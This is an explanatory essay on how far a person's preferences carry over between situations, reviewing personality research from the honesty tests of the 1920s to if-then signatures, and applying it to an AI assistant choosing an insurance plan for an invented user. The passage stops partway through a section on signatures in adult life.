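# How far a person's preferences carry over to new situations, and what that means for personalized AI

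## What it means for a preference to carry over

Preference transfer means using what a person wants in one part of life to predict what they will want in another. Psychologists have studied a similar question for about a century, asking whether someone who is friendly in one setting is also friendly in another. Economists ask whether a person who avoids one kind of financial risk also avoids other kinds. For AI assistants that keep records of their users and act for them, the practical question is how far they can rely on what they have learned before they have to ask the user or fall back on what most people want.

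Suppose Denise has used the same assistant for a year. It books her restaurants, and its notes show that she likes small places and orders dishes she has never tried. It arranges her travel, and she nearly always takes the cheap, nonrefundable fare. It drafts her letters, which she wants short and blunt. In November her employer asks her to pick a health insurance plan, and she hands the choice to the assistant. One plan has a low monthly premium and a high deductible, the amount she must pay herself before the insurer starts to pay. Another costs far more each month and covers almost everything. The assistant's record contains nothing about insurance. Such requests are already common. *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans* (Casolo, 2026) reported that 48 percent of more than 1,000 Americans surveyed had used an AI tool to review health insurance, though the survey came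 from eHealth, an insurance broker.

### The terms

A preference is a person's tendency to favor one option over another, whether she states it or shows it in her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it more narrowly, as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Because a preference is comparative, "Denise likes cheap fares" is shorthand for the more limited claim that, on certain trips and at certain prices, she favored a nonrefundable fare over a more expensive refundable one.

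The encyclopedia also distinguishes partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, from total preferences, which take everything into account. The assistant's notes are mostly partial preferences (cheap, small, unfamiliar), but choosing an insurance plan requires a total preference. Even if every partial preference carried over, Denise might weigh them differently. Price can matter most when she picks a flight and much less when she picks a surgeon. Some researchers think people construct their total preferences only when asked, and that context and wording influence the result. If that is true of insurance, Denise has no total preference for the assistant to discover until she looks at the plans.

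A situation is the circumstances of a choice, including who is present, what is at stake, and how the person interprets them. Rauthmann, Sherman and Funder (2015), in *Principles of Situation Research*, divide information about situations into cues, characteristics and classes. Cues are the facts of who, what, where and when. Characteristics are what those facts mean to the person, such as whether the occasion is pleasant, threatening or a duty. Two employees can open the same enrollment form at the same time and be in different psychological situations if one sees paperwork and the other is waiting for a biopsy result. Classes are groups of similar situations, such as "work situations". A domain is a broad class: health, money, leisure or work.

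Domain labels are a rough guide to which situations are alike. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) distinguish "nominal" situations, which are places and activities such as a dining hall or an arithmetic test, from psychological features that recur across many places, such as criticism from a partner. A researcher's findings about someone in a dining hall may hold only for dining halls, while a reaction to criticism can show up wherever the person is criticized. The nonrefundable fare and the high-deductible plan share a psychological feature, since both cost less now but leave the buyer with a larger loss if something goes wrong. This shared feature is the assistant's best reason for thinking that anything in its travel notes bears on insurance.

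Transfer is using what the assistant learned about Denise in one situation or domain to predict or serve her in another. An out-of-distribution task is one unlike those from which the assistant learned her preferences, such as choosing the insurance plan. Some tasks are more unlike than others. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied the benefit choices of employees at the aluminum company Alcoa and found that a person's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice far better than the riskiness of their retirement investments did. An assistant that had seen Denise choose dental and disability cover would be much better placed to help with her insurance plan than one that had only seen her choose dinner.

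### Correlation and reliability

Much of the evidence on transfer comes as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that shows how closely two measures go together across a group of people. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, uses party attendance as an example. The correlation is positive if people with higher sociability scores attend more parties, and negative if people with higher shyness scores attend fewer. If it is near zero, the score doesn't help predict attendance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.40 means they share 16 percent of their variation.

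The chapter converts the correlation of 0.40 into a success rate of about 70 percent for a prediction that would be right half the time by chance. This conversion assumes that each measure has only two values, high and low, with half of people in each. If the measures are instead continuous and bell-shaped, and each is split at its midpoint, a correlation of 0.40 means that a person falls in the same half on both about 63 percent of the time. That accuracy is useful to a forecaster with many cases, but it gives a single user little assurance about one decision.

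Correlations compare people with one another. Nearly everyone is chattier at a party than while waiting in line at a government office, but a guest who out-talks the others at the party is likely to out-talk them in the line too. Cross-situational consistency means that people keep the same rank order from one situation to another, even if the average level changes. Suppose thrift in travel and thrift in insurance correlated perfectly. Denise would then hold the same rank among her colleagues in both, but the assistant would still need data on other people's choices to learn how much cover someone of that rank buys.

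Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people rather than error. If you ask a hundred people what they would pay for a refundable ticket, their answers will differ partly because the people differ and partly because some are tired, misread the question or have just paid the rent. If the real differences make up 70 percent of the variation, the reliability is 0.70.

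Unreliable measures can make a person's preferences look less consistent than they are. Suppose caution in travel and caution in insurance were exactly the same tendency, and each measure of it had a reliability of 0.50, with unrelated errors. The two measures would correlate at only 0.50, and anyone who took that number at face value would conclude that the tendencies merely overlap. Averaging over many occasions raises reliability because the ups and downs tend to cancel, which is why a person's average behavior is easier to predict than a single act. The assistant can average over a year of Denise's flights, but not over her insurance plans, because she will choose a plan only once.

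### The four parts of a response

A simple model shows which part of Denise's behavior an assistant could hope to carry from travel to insurance:

response = average for the situation + person's general tendency + person's specific reaction to this situation + error

The model comes from a branch of psychology that divides the variation in people's responses into parts. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016) reviews this work, using anxiety as its running example. Some people are more anxious than others in general, and some situations make most people more anxious than other situations do. People also differ in which situations make them anxious. For example, one person is calm while giving a speech or on a first date but highly anxious at funerals. To measure a person's specific reaction to a situation, researchers take the person's score in that situation, subtract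 the person's average over all situations and the situation's average over all people, and then add back the overall average, because it was subtracted twice.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much protection against bad surprises a person buys. In this invented example, the overall average is 50 and the average for health insurance is 60. Denise averages 40 across all situations, so her general tendency is −10. Adding that to the health insurance average gives a forecast of 50. But hospital bills once wiped out her parents' savings, and she has a specific reaction of +25 to health insurance, which makes her settled response 75. On the day, she is in a hurry and picks a plan that scores 72, so the error is −3. The researchers' subtraction gives 72 − 40 − 60 + 50 = 22, which is the sum of her specific reaction and the error. Only repeated observation in the same kind of situation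 can separate the two.

Estimating the average for the situation requires no data on Denise. That average is the basis of the population default, the choice a system would make from what most people want, and it often accounts for the largest share of what an assistant gets right.

A user's general tendency carries over to every situation, but it is harder to learn than the length of her record suggests. Her average over two hundred restaurant bookings mixes her general tendency with her specific reaction to restaurants, and more bookings can't separate the two. The assistant needs different kinds of situations to do that, and restaurants, travel and letters give it about three.

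The assistant misses Denise's specific reaction to a situation if it has never seen her in that situation or in one with the same psychological features. The specific reaction can be large. In the early questionnaire studies of anxiety, specific reactions accounted for 17 percent of the variation, while general tendencies accounted for 8 percent.

Error covers mood, haste, slips of the finger and anything else that would be different tomorrow. The designer partly decides what else counts as error. According to the review, the theory of test reliability uses the same arithmetic with test items in place of situations, and it counts a person's unusual reaction to one item as measurement error. A designer who reduces all of Denise's choices to a single "risk tolerance" score treats her unusual reaction to hospitals as error too. Mischel and Shoda objected to this practice in personality research,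 arguing that some of the variation from situation to situation is a stable part of the person.

### Three ways for transfer to fail

Suppose the assistant picks the plan with the high deductible, citing the cheap fares, and Denise is dismayed. Several mistakes could have led to that choice.

Perhaps the preference was never general. Denise gambles on airfares because the most she can lose is the price of a ticket, and she has never gambled on anything bigger. If so, the assistant mistook a specific reaction for a general tendency. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models can recognize good and bad uses of personal information, gives a smaller example. A user once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. Later, the user says that budget is not a concern for a child's birthday, but the assistant keeps the party cheap because of the Las Vegas decision.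 More data from the old domain cannot correct this kind of mistake, because another hundred flights would only make the assistant more certain about the user's preferences for flights.

The system may also have misread her. If her employer paid for most of those trips and allowed only the cheapest fare, the record reflects company policy. A record can also be accurate at first and become outdated. In another scenario from Liu and colleagues, a user looking for a college program insists that it be fully online, then gets predictable working hours and accepts programs held partly in person. The faulty reply still considers only fully online programs. In both of these cases, better evidence from the original domain does help, and a single question about the flights might have exposed the first mistake.

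The assistant may also be right about a preference and how broad it is, but wrong to use it, for instance because the plan must also cover Denise's husband, who needs regular treatment. Applicability is whether a preference the user really holds should guide the answer in the present situation. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) labels each stored preference "apply" or "suppress" afresh, depending on the recipient, the task or the query. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and is standing at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. The user's taste has not changed, but it does not help in deciding what to order.

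These mistakes can be hard to tell apart because the same fact can be recorded in more than one way. The record could say that Denise "takes chances when little is at stake", which is a narrow preference, or that she "takes chances" except when much is at stake, which is a broad preference with an exception. Denise's explanation would usually settle which mistake the assistant had made. She might say that she never liked those fares, that she treats flights and hospitals differently, or that she would take the risk for herself but not for her husband.

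### Behavior and preference

Most of the psychological research measures what people do or how they react, such as how often children at a summer camp become verbally aggressive or how anxious people feel before a speech. Preferences shape these responses, but so do abilities, constraints and beliefs. In one experiment in the 2016 review, strangers played a warfare video game in pairs, and stable differences between players accounted for 63 percent of the variation in their measured performance. This is consistency of skill, and someone who plays well with every partner may still dislike the game.

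Behavior depends on constraints as well as preferences, so a correlation between behavior in two situations is indirect evidence about preferences and can overstate or understate how far they carry over. A tight budget limits Denise in restaurants, at airports and at the pharmacy, and can make her look consistently thrifty when she would spend freely if she could. When the constraints differ from place to place, steady preferences produce behavior that looks erratic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange. An observer who saw only the first basket might conclude that Erna doesn't like apples.

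One option is to define preference as whatever a person chooses, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. This definition is little help to an assistant, which has to know what Denise would want once her employer's travel policy no longer applies to her. It also leaves out beliefs, though complex choices depend on what people expect from each option. Two people who dislike risk equally will buy different insurance if one of them expects to be ill.

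Researchers can infer preferences more accurately from real choices when they can see the options. In the Alcoa records, Einav and colleagues could see each employee's menu of insurance plans and their prices. The plans differed only in how much financial risk they left with the employee, so a preference for a particular doctor could not explain the choice. Even so, an employee who chose the least coverage may have been willing to take risks, or may have expected a healthy year.

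## How consistently people behave from one situation to another

An assistant that uses Denise's plane tickets to choose her insurance relies on her having a general tendency that affects both choices. Since the 1920s psychologists have tried to measure how strong such tendencies are, usually by observing the same people in several situations and correlating the results. The correlations were low from the start, and researchers argued for decades over whether people lack general tendencies or a single observation is a poor way to detect them.

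### Honesty tests and a summer camp

In a 1928 talk, the psychologist Mark May warned that "we cannot assume transfer of training from one situation to another" (quoted in Fairchild's 2006 dissertation on character education). American schools in the 1920s taught honesty as a general virtue, and many educators expected a child who learned it in class to practice it at home and at play. May and Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, were then testing that expectation in the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University.

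For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), researchers gave 10,865 pupils an average of four hours of tests each. They wanted natural situations where a child could cheat without suspecting a test, and results that left no doubt about what the child had done. In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions and the researchers secretly copied the papers. Later they returned the unmarked originals with an answer key and asked the pupils to score their own work. They then compared each paper with its copy to see which answers the pupil had changed. To measure stealing, an examiner gave each pupil a numbered box of puzzles that also held a dime, apparently part of some other puzzle, and afterward checked the boxes to see who had kept it. Other tests gave children a chance to peep during a puzzle they had to solve with their eyes shut, exaggerate their athletic results, cheat at party games or get forbidden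 help with homework.

Hartshorne and May found that the correlation between children's honesty in any two situations was only about 0.20, and concluded that honesty is not a unified trait. According to Fairchild, their "doctrine of specificity" holds that a child's conduct depends mainly on the circumstances, what the child has learned in similar situations, and whether the child sees what the behavior implies. May thought that habits transfer only between situations with elements in common.

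The data don't fully support the doctrine. A correlation of 0.20 is low but not zero, and each test was a brief, noisy measure of a child's honesty. For example, a pupil who knew every word had no reason to change an answer, and one who left the dime may not have noticed it. Hartshorne and May also found that honesty went with intelligence and with social and economic background, which suggests that something about a child does carry over, though a bright pupil also has less need to cheat on a vocabulary test. They noted that they had measured deception only in the types of situations they studied.

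Theodore Newcomb got a similar result in 1929 for morally neutral behavior. Mischel (2004) recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that Newcomb studied 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp to see whether some were consistently more outgoing than others. Daily records included how much of the time each boy talked at the table and how much he worked or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14. The result shocked Newcomb, who eventually left the field for social psychology.

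### Mischel's ceiling

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed the evidence on how consistently people behave. It introduced the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between trait scores from questionnaires and almost any measure that was not a questionnaire. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, notes that later writers treated 0.30 as an upper limit and that Richard Nisbett raised this limit to 0.40 in 1980.

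In the debate that followed, people applied the same ceiling to correlations between behavior in one situation and behavior in another. These are separate from correlations between self-descriptions and behavior, and an assistant may need both. If Denise writes in her profile that she is cautious and the assistant picks an insurance plan on that basis, it is predicting a choice from a self-description. If it uses her fares instead, it is predicting one kind of behavior from another. Mischel acknowledged that questionnaires often agree much more closely with each other than with other measures. A user's answers to several questions about herself can therefore be consistent with each other and still be a weak guide to what she will do.

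Several causes acting at once would keep such correlations low even if traits were real and researchers measured them perfectly. Funder cites a 1989 analysis by Stephan Ahadi and Ed Diener, who argued that 0.40 is about the highest correlation one could expect when behavior has several causes. If a behavior has *n* independent, equally strong causes and no others, each correlates with it at 1/√*n*. Denise's choice of plan might depend on her caution, her budget, her health, her husband's needs, her trust in the insurer and how much of a hurry she is in. If those six causes met the same conditions, caution would correlate with the choice at 0.41.

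Defenders of personality research also asked whether situations predict behavior any better than personality does. Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous social psychology experiments to correlations, which the W. W. Norton chapter lists. In the studies of bystanders, the number of other people present correlated with helping at −0.38. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, the victim's isolation from the participant correlated with obedience at 0.42. A later review of the wider literature found an average situational effect of only 0.21.

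This comparison makes it hard to dismiss personality as trivial while treating situations as powerful. But it doesn't make a forecast about Denise any more accurate. It also doesn't show that situations matter little in everyday life, because a typical experiment changes only one feature of a setting, and a party and a funeral differ by much more than that.

### The Carleton College study

The correlations may have been low because researchers had chosen the wrong behaviors. A psychologist might count tidy notes and punctual attendance as signs of the same trait when the students see no connection. Mischel and Philip Peake tried to rule this out in a study of 63 students at Carleton College, published in 1982. They first asked undergraduates at the college which behaviors counted as conscientious there, and in which settings. Observers then recorded those behaviors repeatedly over a semester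 in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library.

The students still varied a great deal from one kind of situation to another. According to Mischel, the data agreed with earlier findings like Newcomb's, and a student could rank above most others in one situation and distinctly below most in another. Yet within a single kind of situation, students behaved much the same way from one occasion to the next. This makes the low correlations hard to explain as measurement error alone, because noisy records would make a student's behavior look inconsistent within the library as well as between the library and the dormitory.

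In 1974, Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested that the low averages hid a group of consistent people, because a trait might matter to some people and be irrelevant to others. They proposed that researchers first pick out the people who consider themselves consistent. Mischel and Shoda report that in the same Carleton data, students who thought of themselves as consistently conscientious were not significantly more consistent across situations than students who thought of themselves as variable. They were, however, steadier over time within particular types of situations.

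This is a problem for an assistant that asks Denise whether she is always like this. She may honestly say yes because she has booked the same sort of fare thirty times, but those bookings only show that she is consistent about fares.

### Averaging over many situations

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that researchers had been correlating single acts, and that a single act is about as unreliable as a single question on a test. Epstein argued that averages over many occasions do show stable differences between people.

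The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had used since early in the twentieth century to work out how much longer tests improve reliability, gives the size of the effect. If measures from any two situations correlate at *r*, then the averages of two sets of *k* situations correlate at:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose *r* is 0.16, which is in the range the early studies found, and each average covers 20 situations. The formula gives 20 × 0.16 / (1 + 19 × 0.16), or 3.2 / 4.04, which is 0.79.

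The reason is easiest to see with totals, which correlate exactly as averages do. If every measure is scaled to have a variance of 1, pairing each of the 20 measures in one set with each of the 20 in the other gives 400 pairs with a covariance of 0.16 each, so the covariance between the totals is 64. The variance of each total is 80.8, of which 20 comes from the measures' own variances and 60.8 from the 380 ordered pairs within the set, at 0.16 each. The correlation is therefore 64 divided by 80.8, or 0.79. As the sets grow, the number of pairs rises with the square of *k*, while the sum of the measures' own variances rises only in proportion to *k*, so what the situations have in common eventually accounts for most of each total's variance.

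With 5 situations in each average, the correlation would be 0.49, and with 10 it would be 0.66. It would take 48 situations to reach 0.90. Newcomb's 0.14 implies a correlation of 0.77 between two averages of 21 camp situations each. So the records that seemed to show no personality would have ranked the boys fairly dependably if Newcomb had averaged them. Later research has found similar stability. Funder cites a 2008 study by Marc Fournier, Debbie Moskowitz and David Zuroff in which people's general dispositions had stabilities of around 0.80.

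Mischel and Shoda accept this arithmetic but compare the resulting averages to a climate record. Averages reliably show that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, which is useful to know, but a meteorologist who studied only averages would learn little about tomorrow's weather. Similarly, averaging a person's behavior helps much less in predicting one new choice than in predicting another average.

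The formula uses the number of different situations, and repeated observations of the same one are a poor substitute. In the four-part model of a response, the average for the situation is the same for everybody, so it can be set aside. Suppose that general tendencies account for 16 percent of the remaining variation in a single observation, specific reactions to situations for 34 percent and error for 50 percent. (The last two figures are invented.) Two observations in different situations then correlate at 0.16, as before. If an assistant compares the average of 20 observations from restaurants with the average of 20 from airports, the variation due to error shrinks to a twentieth of its size. The variation due to specific reactions does not shrink, because the same reaction is present in every observation of a given situation. The correlation rises only to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.34 + 0.025),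 or 0.30, and more observations of the same two situations could not raise it above 0.32.

The situations also have to be of the kind being predicted. Twenty varied leisure activities can give a dependable estimate of how someone behaves at leisure. Whether that estimate holds for medical decisions depends on how closely behavior in the two kinds of situation correlates, and the formula doesn't give that correlation.

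### Why some behaviors are more consistent than others

Funder and Randall Colvin published a more encouraging study in 1991. They filmed 140 undergraduates in each of three laboratory settings, then compared each student's behavior across the settings and with descriptions of the student's personality from friends and acquaintances. They found impressive consistency when they described behavior by its psychological meaning. A physical description can miss this consistency. For example, someone might dominate one conversation by talking at length and another by asking all the questions, but a count of words spoken would make these look like opposite behaviors.

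According to the W. W. Norton chapter, expressive behavior, such as how loudly a person talks or how much they gesture, was more consistent across situations than behavior directed at a goal, such as trying to impress someone. Most people don't decide how loudly to talk each time they enter a new situation, so their volume tends to stay similar. Trying to impress someone makes sense only when someone worth impressing is present, and people differ over who that is.

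By this reasoning, Denise's preference for short, blunt letters is more likely to carry over to her emails than her choice of fares is to carry over to insurance. A writing style is partly a habit of expression, while buying a ticket or a health plan is a means to an end, and the ends differ. Most decisions people would want to hand over to an assistant are probably like these purchases.

Funder and Colvin also found that a behavior's consistency was independent of how much its average changed with the setting. So an assistant can't tell from a large change in the average whether the differences between individuals have stayed the same. It needs to have observed the same people in both settings. However, the three settings were all laboratory sessions, which presumably differed less from one another than an airline website differs from a hospital. The consistency Funder and Colvin observed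 is therefore likely to be toward the high end of what an assistant would find across domains.

The breadth of a description also affects how far it carries over to new situations. Funder gives the example of Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home, and who at home gives way to her husband over dinner but not over money. Each refinement makes the description more accurate, but there is no obvious place to stop, and eventually the description covers only the situations where someone has already seen Mary dominate. A broader inference can extend to things nobody has seen yet, but it is riskier. For example, an observer might guess that someone with many friends is an extravert and therefore likes loud music, and could easily be wrong.

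Designers of assistants face the same tradeoff between accuracy and breadth. A note that Denise "buys nonrefundable tickets for domestic flights under $200" would predict those purchases very well but wouldn't help when she asks about insurance. A note that she "accepts risk to save money" would apply to insurance but may be false. The low correlations in the research are a reason to mark the broad note as a guess and store it with the flight purchases that led to it.

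### Variation in daily life

The studies so far sampled a limited set of situations that researchers had picked in advance. William Fleeson and others instead followed people through ordinary days using experience sampling, in which participants report several times a day on what they have just been doing or feeling. Each report measures a state, which is the level of a trait that a person shows at that moment. Fleeson described a trait as a person's whole distribution of states, including its average, spread and shape. On this view, a sociable person is more sociable than others on average but still has plenty of unsociable hours.

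*How Stable, Really?* (Gori, Dewey and colleagues, 2022) summarizes work by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher, who combined a number of studies in which people rated their behavior over the previous half hour. Behavior varied more within a typical person than between people, especially behavior related to extraversion and conscientiousness. In Fleeson and Gallagher's words, "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". Trait questionnaires still predicted a person's overall level of a behavior well.

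Gori and colleagues added two case studies. Two students, under the names Bob and Alice, rated their personality and mood about twice an hour for up to a week. On a scale from 1 to 100, Alice's personality ratings ranged over 64 points on average and her mood ratings over 59, while Bob's ranged over 58 and 46. Both students' personality ratings therefore varied more than their mood ratings, even though personality traits are supposed to be lasting. But two people are a very small sample, and part of the difference may be noise, because the personality inventory had only two items per trait, while each mood score combined nine or ten adjectives, which reduces the effect of a slip on any one of them.

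Larger studies express the same idea as the share of variation in states that lies between people. This share is also the correlation to expect between two randomly chosen moments from each person's life, because the person is all that the two moments reliably share, so it can be compared with the older coefficients without squaring. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that put the share at 18 to 33 percent for the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), with the rest of the variation occurring within people. These figures correspond to correlations of 0.18 to 0.33, a range that includes Hartshorne and May's 0.20 and starts just above Newcomb's 0.14. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of 20 random moments would correlate at 0.81 to 0.91.

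Their own data gave higher figures. In the larger of two studies, 1,596 adults in Germany, Austria and Switzerland answered short surveys up to five times a day, for a total of 72,211 reports. Differences between people accounted for from 48 percent (extraversion) to 58 percent (agreeableness) of the variation in states. In the other, 186 students met online every week in small groups for a fixed program of discussions. There, the share ranged from 29 percent for extraversion to 56 percent for agreeableness.

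The wording of the surveys may explain some of the gap between these results and the older ones. Participants in both studies rated how well words such as "shy" and "sociable" described them, and their answers may reflect how they see themselves in general as well as how they were at that moment. The adults in the larger study also sent most of their reports from private and leisure settings, and people have less reason to vary when their situations are similar. Measurement error has the opposite effect. It makes people look less consistent because it counts as variation within people. The student study used a shorter and less reliable questionnaire, which would have lowered its figures.

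The share of variation that lies between people therefore depends on the measure and on how varied the situations are. The lower figures seem the safer guide for an assistant, because users will ask for help in situations that vary more than evenings at home do, and because self-ratings are likely to look more consistent than people's choices.

### What each side of the debate established

Mischel and other critics of broad traits established that a person's behavior in one situation is weak evidence about their behavior in a different one, and decades of further research have not overturned this. The result held for honesty, sociability and conscientiousness, in both hidden tests and open observation. It also held at Carleton, even though students had chosen the behaviors themselves. The evidence is against some critics' further claims that personality hardly matters and that people imagine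 the consistency they see in each other. Funder points out that trait measures predict both important long-term outcomes in people's lives and specific acts in the laboratory.

Epstein and other defenders of traits showed that lasting differences between people become visible when enough observations are averaged. Their evidence is compatible with the critics', because the same people's behavior on the same days can correlate at 0.16 between single situations and at 0.79 between averages. Mischel later wrote that both camps were wrong to treat the person and the situation as competing explanations, as if the more one explained, the less the other could.

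Which number matters depends on the assistant's task. If Denise hands over hundreds of small, varied decisions, and the assistant has already seen her in many kinds of situations, relying on her average behavior can work reasonably well over the year, even though many single guesses will be wrong. For her insurance plan, the critics' low correlations are the relevant ones, because it is a single decision in an unfamiliar domain with real money at stake.

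At Carleton, the ways a student's behavior differed from one kind of situation to another tended to persist through the semester. This suggests that averaging removes some stable patterns that an assistant could learn.

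## Stable if-then patterns in individual behavior

Suppose Denise's assistant sorts her flights by how much a delay would matter. When she visits friends, she books tight connections, because arriving late would only be annoying. For a wedding or a presentation, she flies out the day before and pays for an extra hotel night. An assistant that averages these trips instead will record that she is moderately cautious, which is wrong about almost every trip. Psychologists call such a pattern an if-then signature, meaning that a person regularly acts one way in one kind of situation and another way in a different kind.

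Denise's signature would predict her choice of insurance plan better than her average would, because too little cover could also cost her a great deal. But any dozen flights will show some pattern by chance, so the assistant should rely on a signature only if such patterns tend to repeat.

### The summer camp study

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for repeating patterns in the behavior of children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week residential summer camp. Mischel describes the camp as a treatment program for children with behavior problems, particularly aggression and poor self-regulation.

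To decide what to count as a situation, the researchers asked children and staff to describe other campers as fully as they could. People often added conditions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Most of these conditions could be sorted by whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers chose five situations on that basis. Three were unpleasant: another child teased, provoked or threatened the child, an adult gave a warning, or an adult imposed a time-out. The other two were a friendly approach from another child and praise from an adult.

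Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over the summer and recorded how the child behaved in each situation. Almost any child is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so raw frequencies would have made the children's patterns look alike. To avoid this, the researchers standardized the scores within each situation. A score of 0 meant the child was as aggressive as the average camper in that situation, and a score of 1 meant one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average. Each child's profile consisted of five scores, one for each situation. The researchers calculated every profile twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two versions.

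Mischel and Shoda show the profiles of two children for verbal aggression. Child 9 scored more than two standard deviations above average when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive, compared with other campers, when another child made a friendly approach, and not especially aggressive after a warning. The two versions of the profile correlated at 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. These were the averages for all the children:

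| Behavior | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | no result | 0.32 |

Physical aggression has no result for all five situations because only one child all summer became physically aggressive after praise.

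In the four-part model of a response, standardizing removes the average for the situation. The correlation then removes the child's general tendency, because it compares only the ups and downs of the two profiles. Only the child's specific reactions and error remain. If the errors in the two sets of occasions are unrelated, the correlation is roughly the share of the remaining variation that comes from specific reactions. For verbal aggression, a little under half of this variation was therefore stable. If the children had no specific reactions, the average correlation would have been about zero.

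Children differed reliably in whether teasing by another child, a warning or a time-out provoked the most verbal aggression. All three situations are unpleasant, so the results suggest that some if-then patterns are quite fine-grained.

The averages are better evidence than the two children's individual results. With only five points in a profile, two random profiles would correlate at 0.49 or more about one time in five, and at 0.89 or more about one time in fifty. So a camp with many children would produce a few high correlations even if no child had a signature. The sample also limits the conclusions, because children in treatment for aggression may react to provocation in unusually distinctive ways.

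However, there is some evidence of signatures in college students. Mischel and Shoda went back to the Carleton College data and calculated profiles for the students who considered themselves consistently conscientious. These students were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5. The correlation for students who considered themselves inconsistent was negligible.

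### Cognitive-affective system theory

Mischel and Shoda proposed cognitive-affective system theory to explain how one stable personality could produce such varied behavior. The theory describes personality as a network with five kinds of units:

- encodings, which are the categories a person uses for themselves, other people and events
- expectancies and beliefs, including beliefs about what one is able to do
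- affects, meaning feelings and bodily reactions
- goals and values
- competencies and plans, meaning the things a person knows how to do and their strategies for doing them

A feature of the situation activates some of these units. They activate or inhibit others through their connections, and this continues until a plan becomes active enough to produce behavior. The behavior often changes the situation, and the process starts again.

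Mischel and Shoda give the example of someone waiting for medical test results. The person interprets certain features of the situation as a threat to their health. This causes anxiety, which makes the person look for further signs of danger, and any they find strengthen the sense of threat. The sense of threat also activates a belief that nothing can be done, which adds to the anxiety and leads the person to expect bad news. Together, the anxiety and the expectation activate defensive plans. Much of this happens at the same time.

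People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units connect. The connections stay much the same across situations, while the active units change. The word "deductible" might remind Denise of the hospital bills that wiped out her parents' savings, and that dread might push her toward the most generous plan. A nonrefundable fare has no connection to those memories, so she sees only a bargain. Her choices look inconsistent even though she hasn't changed.

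The theory can also explain behavior that seems contradictory. Mischel and Shoda describe how a man who is highly sensitive to rejection may become angry and controlling when his partner pays attention to someone else, yet be unusually tender when he is courting her or when she is about to leave. They suggest asking whether both kinds of behavior serve the same goal, rather than assuming that only one of them reflects the real man.

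The researchers simulated 100 people on a computer to test whether such a network could produce signatures. The simulated people differed only in their networks' connections, and none had a unit for a general trait such as friendliness. When the researchers exposed them to 15 situations, the stability of their profiles averaged 0.66, and 90 of the 100 had a stability above 0.20. The simulated people also differed in their average behavior, so a general tendency can emerge from many specific reactions without a separate cause.

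The simulation shows that such a network can produce signatures, but it is not evidence that people's minds work this way. We also learn little from the size of the 0.66, because it depends on how much randomness the researchers put into the model. With so many possible connections, a researcher could explain almost any pattern after seeing it. To make predictions, Mischel and Shoda recommend first mapping the thoughts and feelings that matter in a particular domain, such as responses to information about one's breast cancer risk. The designers of a general assistant would need such maps for many domains.

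### Why features should generalize better than places

Early studies of consistency usually compared behavior across nominal situations, such as the playground or woodworking. The camp researchers instead defined situations by their psychological features. These features recur in many places, so a child's reaction to one might help predict behavior somewhere new.

Suppose a boy responds with verbal aggression to 50 percent of warnings from adults and 5 percent of friendly approaches from other children. In the dining hall, where a typical ten encounters are two warnings and eight friendly approaches, he averages 2 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.4 outbursts. In woodworking, where counselors are nervous about the sharp tools, ten encounters are typically eight warnings and two approaches, so he averages 4.1. An observer who records only where the outbursts happen will conclude that something about woodworking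 upsets him and won't be able to predict his behavior at the swimming pool. If the observer instead records how he responds to warnings and friendly approaches, a rough idea of how often adults give warnings at the pool is enough for a prediction, and watching other children there can provide it.

The feature for Denise's assistant to record might be how much she stands to lose, which matters for rental cars and insurance as well as flights. Recording it would help with the insurance plan if the size of the possible loss really drives her choices.

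It may be hard to know which features of a situation matter to a person. Mischel and Shoda warn that if researchers choose features that mean nothing to the people they study, the patterns they find will be unstable. Some important features are also invisible to an observer. A teenager who has milk spilled on them in a cafeteria line will react according to whether they see it as an accident or as teasing. Other features are internal, such as being lonely or sad. Denise's assistant, for example, can see the size of a deductible but not what it reminds her of.

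The camp study provides only indirect evidence that features generalize better. The five situations came up in many places around the camp, so the stable profiles were not tied to any single place. But all the observations came from one camp in one summer, so they don't show whether Child 9 also became aggressive when a teacher gave a warning at school.

### Signatures in adult life

Later researchers have looked for signatures in adults with experience sampling. In each report, participants rate the situation, for example by how much work needs doing, and also rate their own state, such as how hardworking they are being. For each person, the researchers then estimate:

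state = personal baseline + slope × rating of the situation + error

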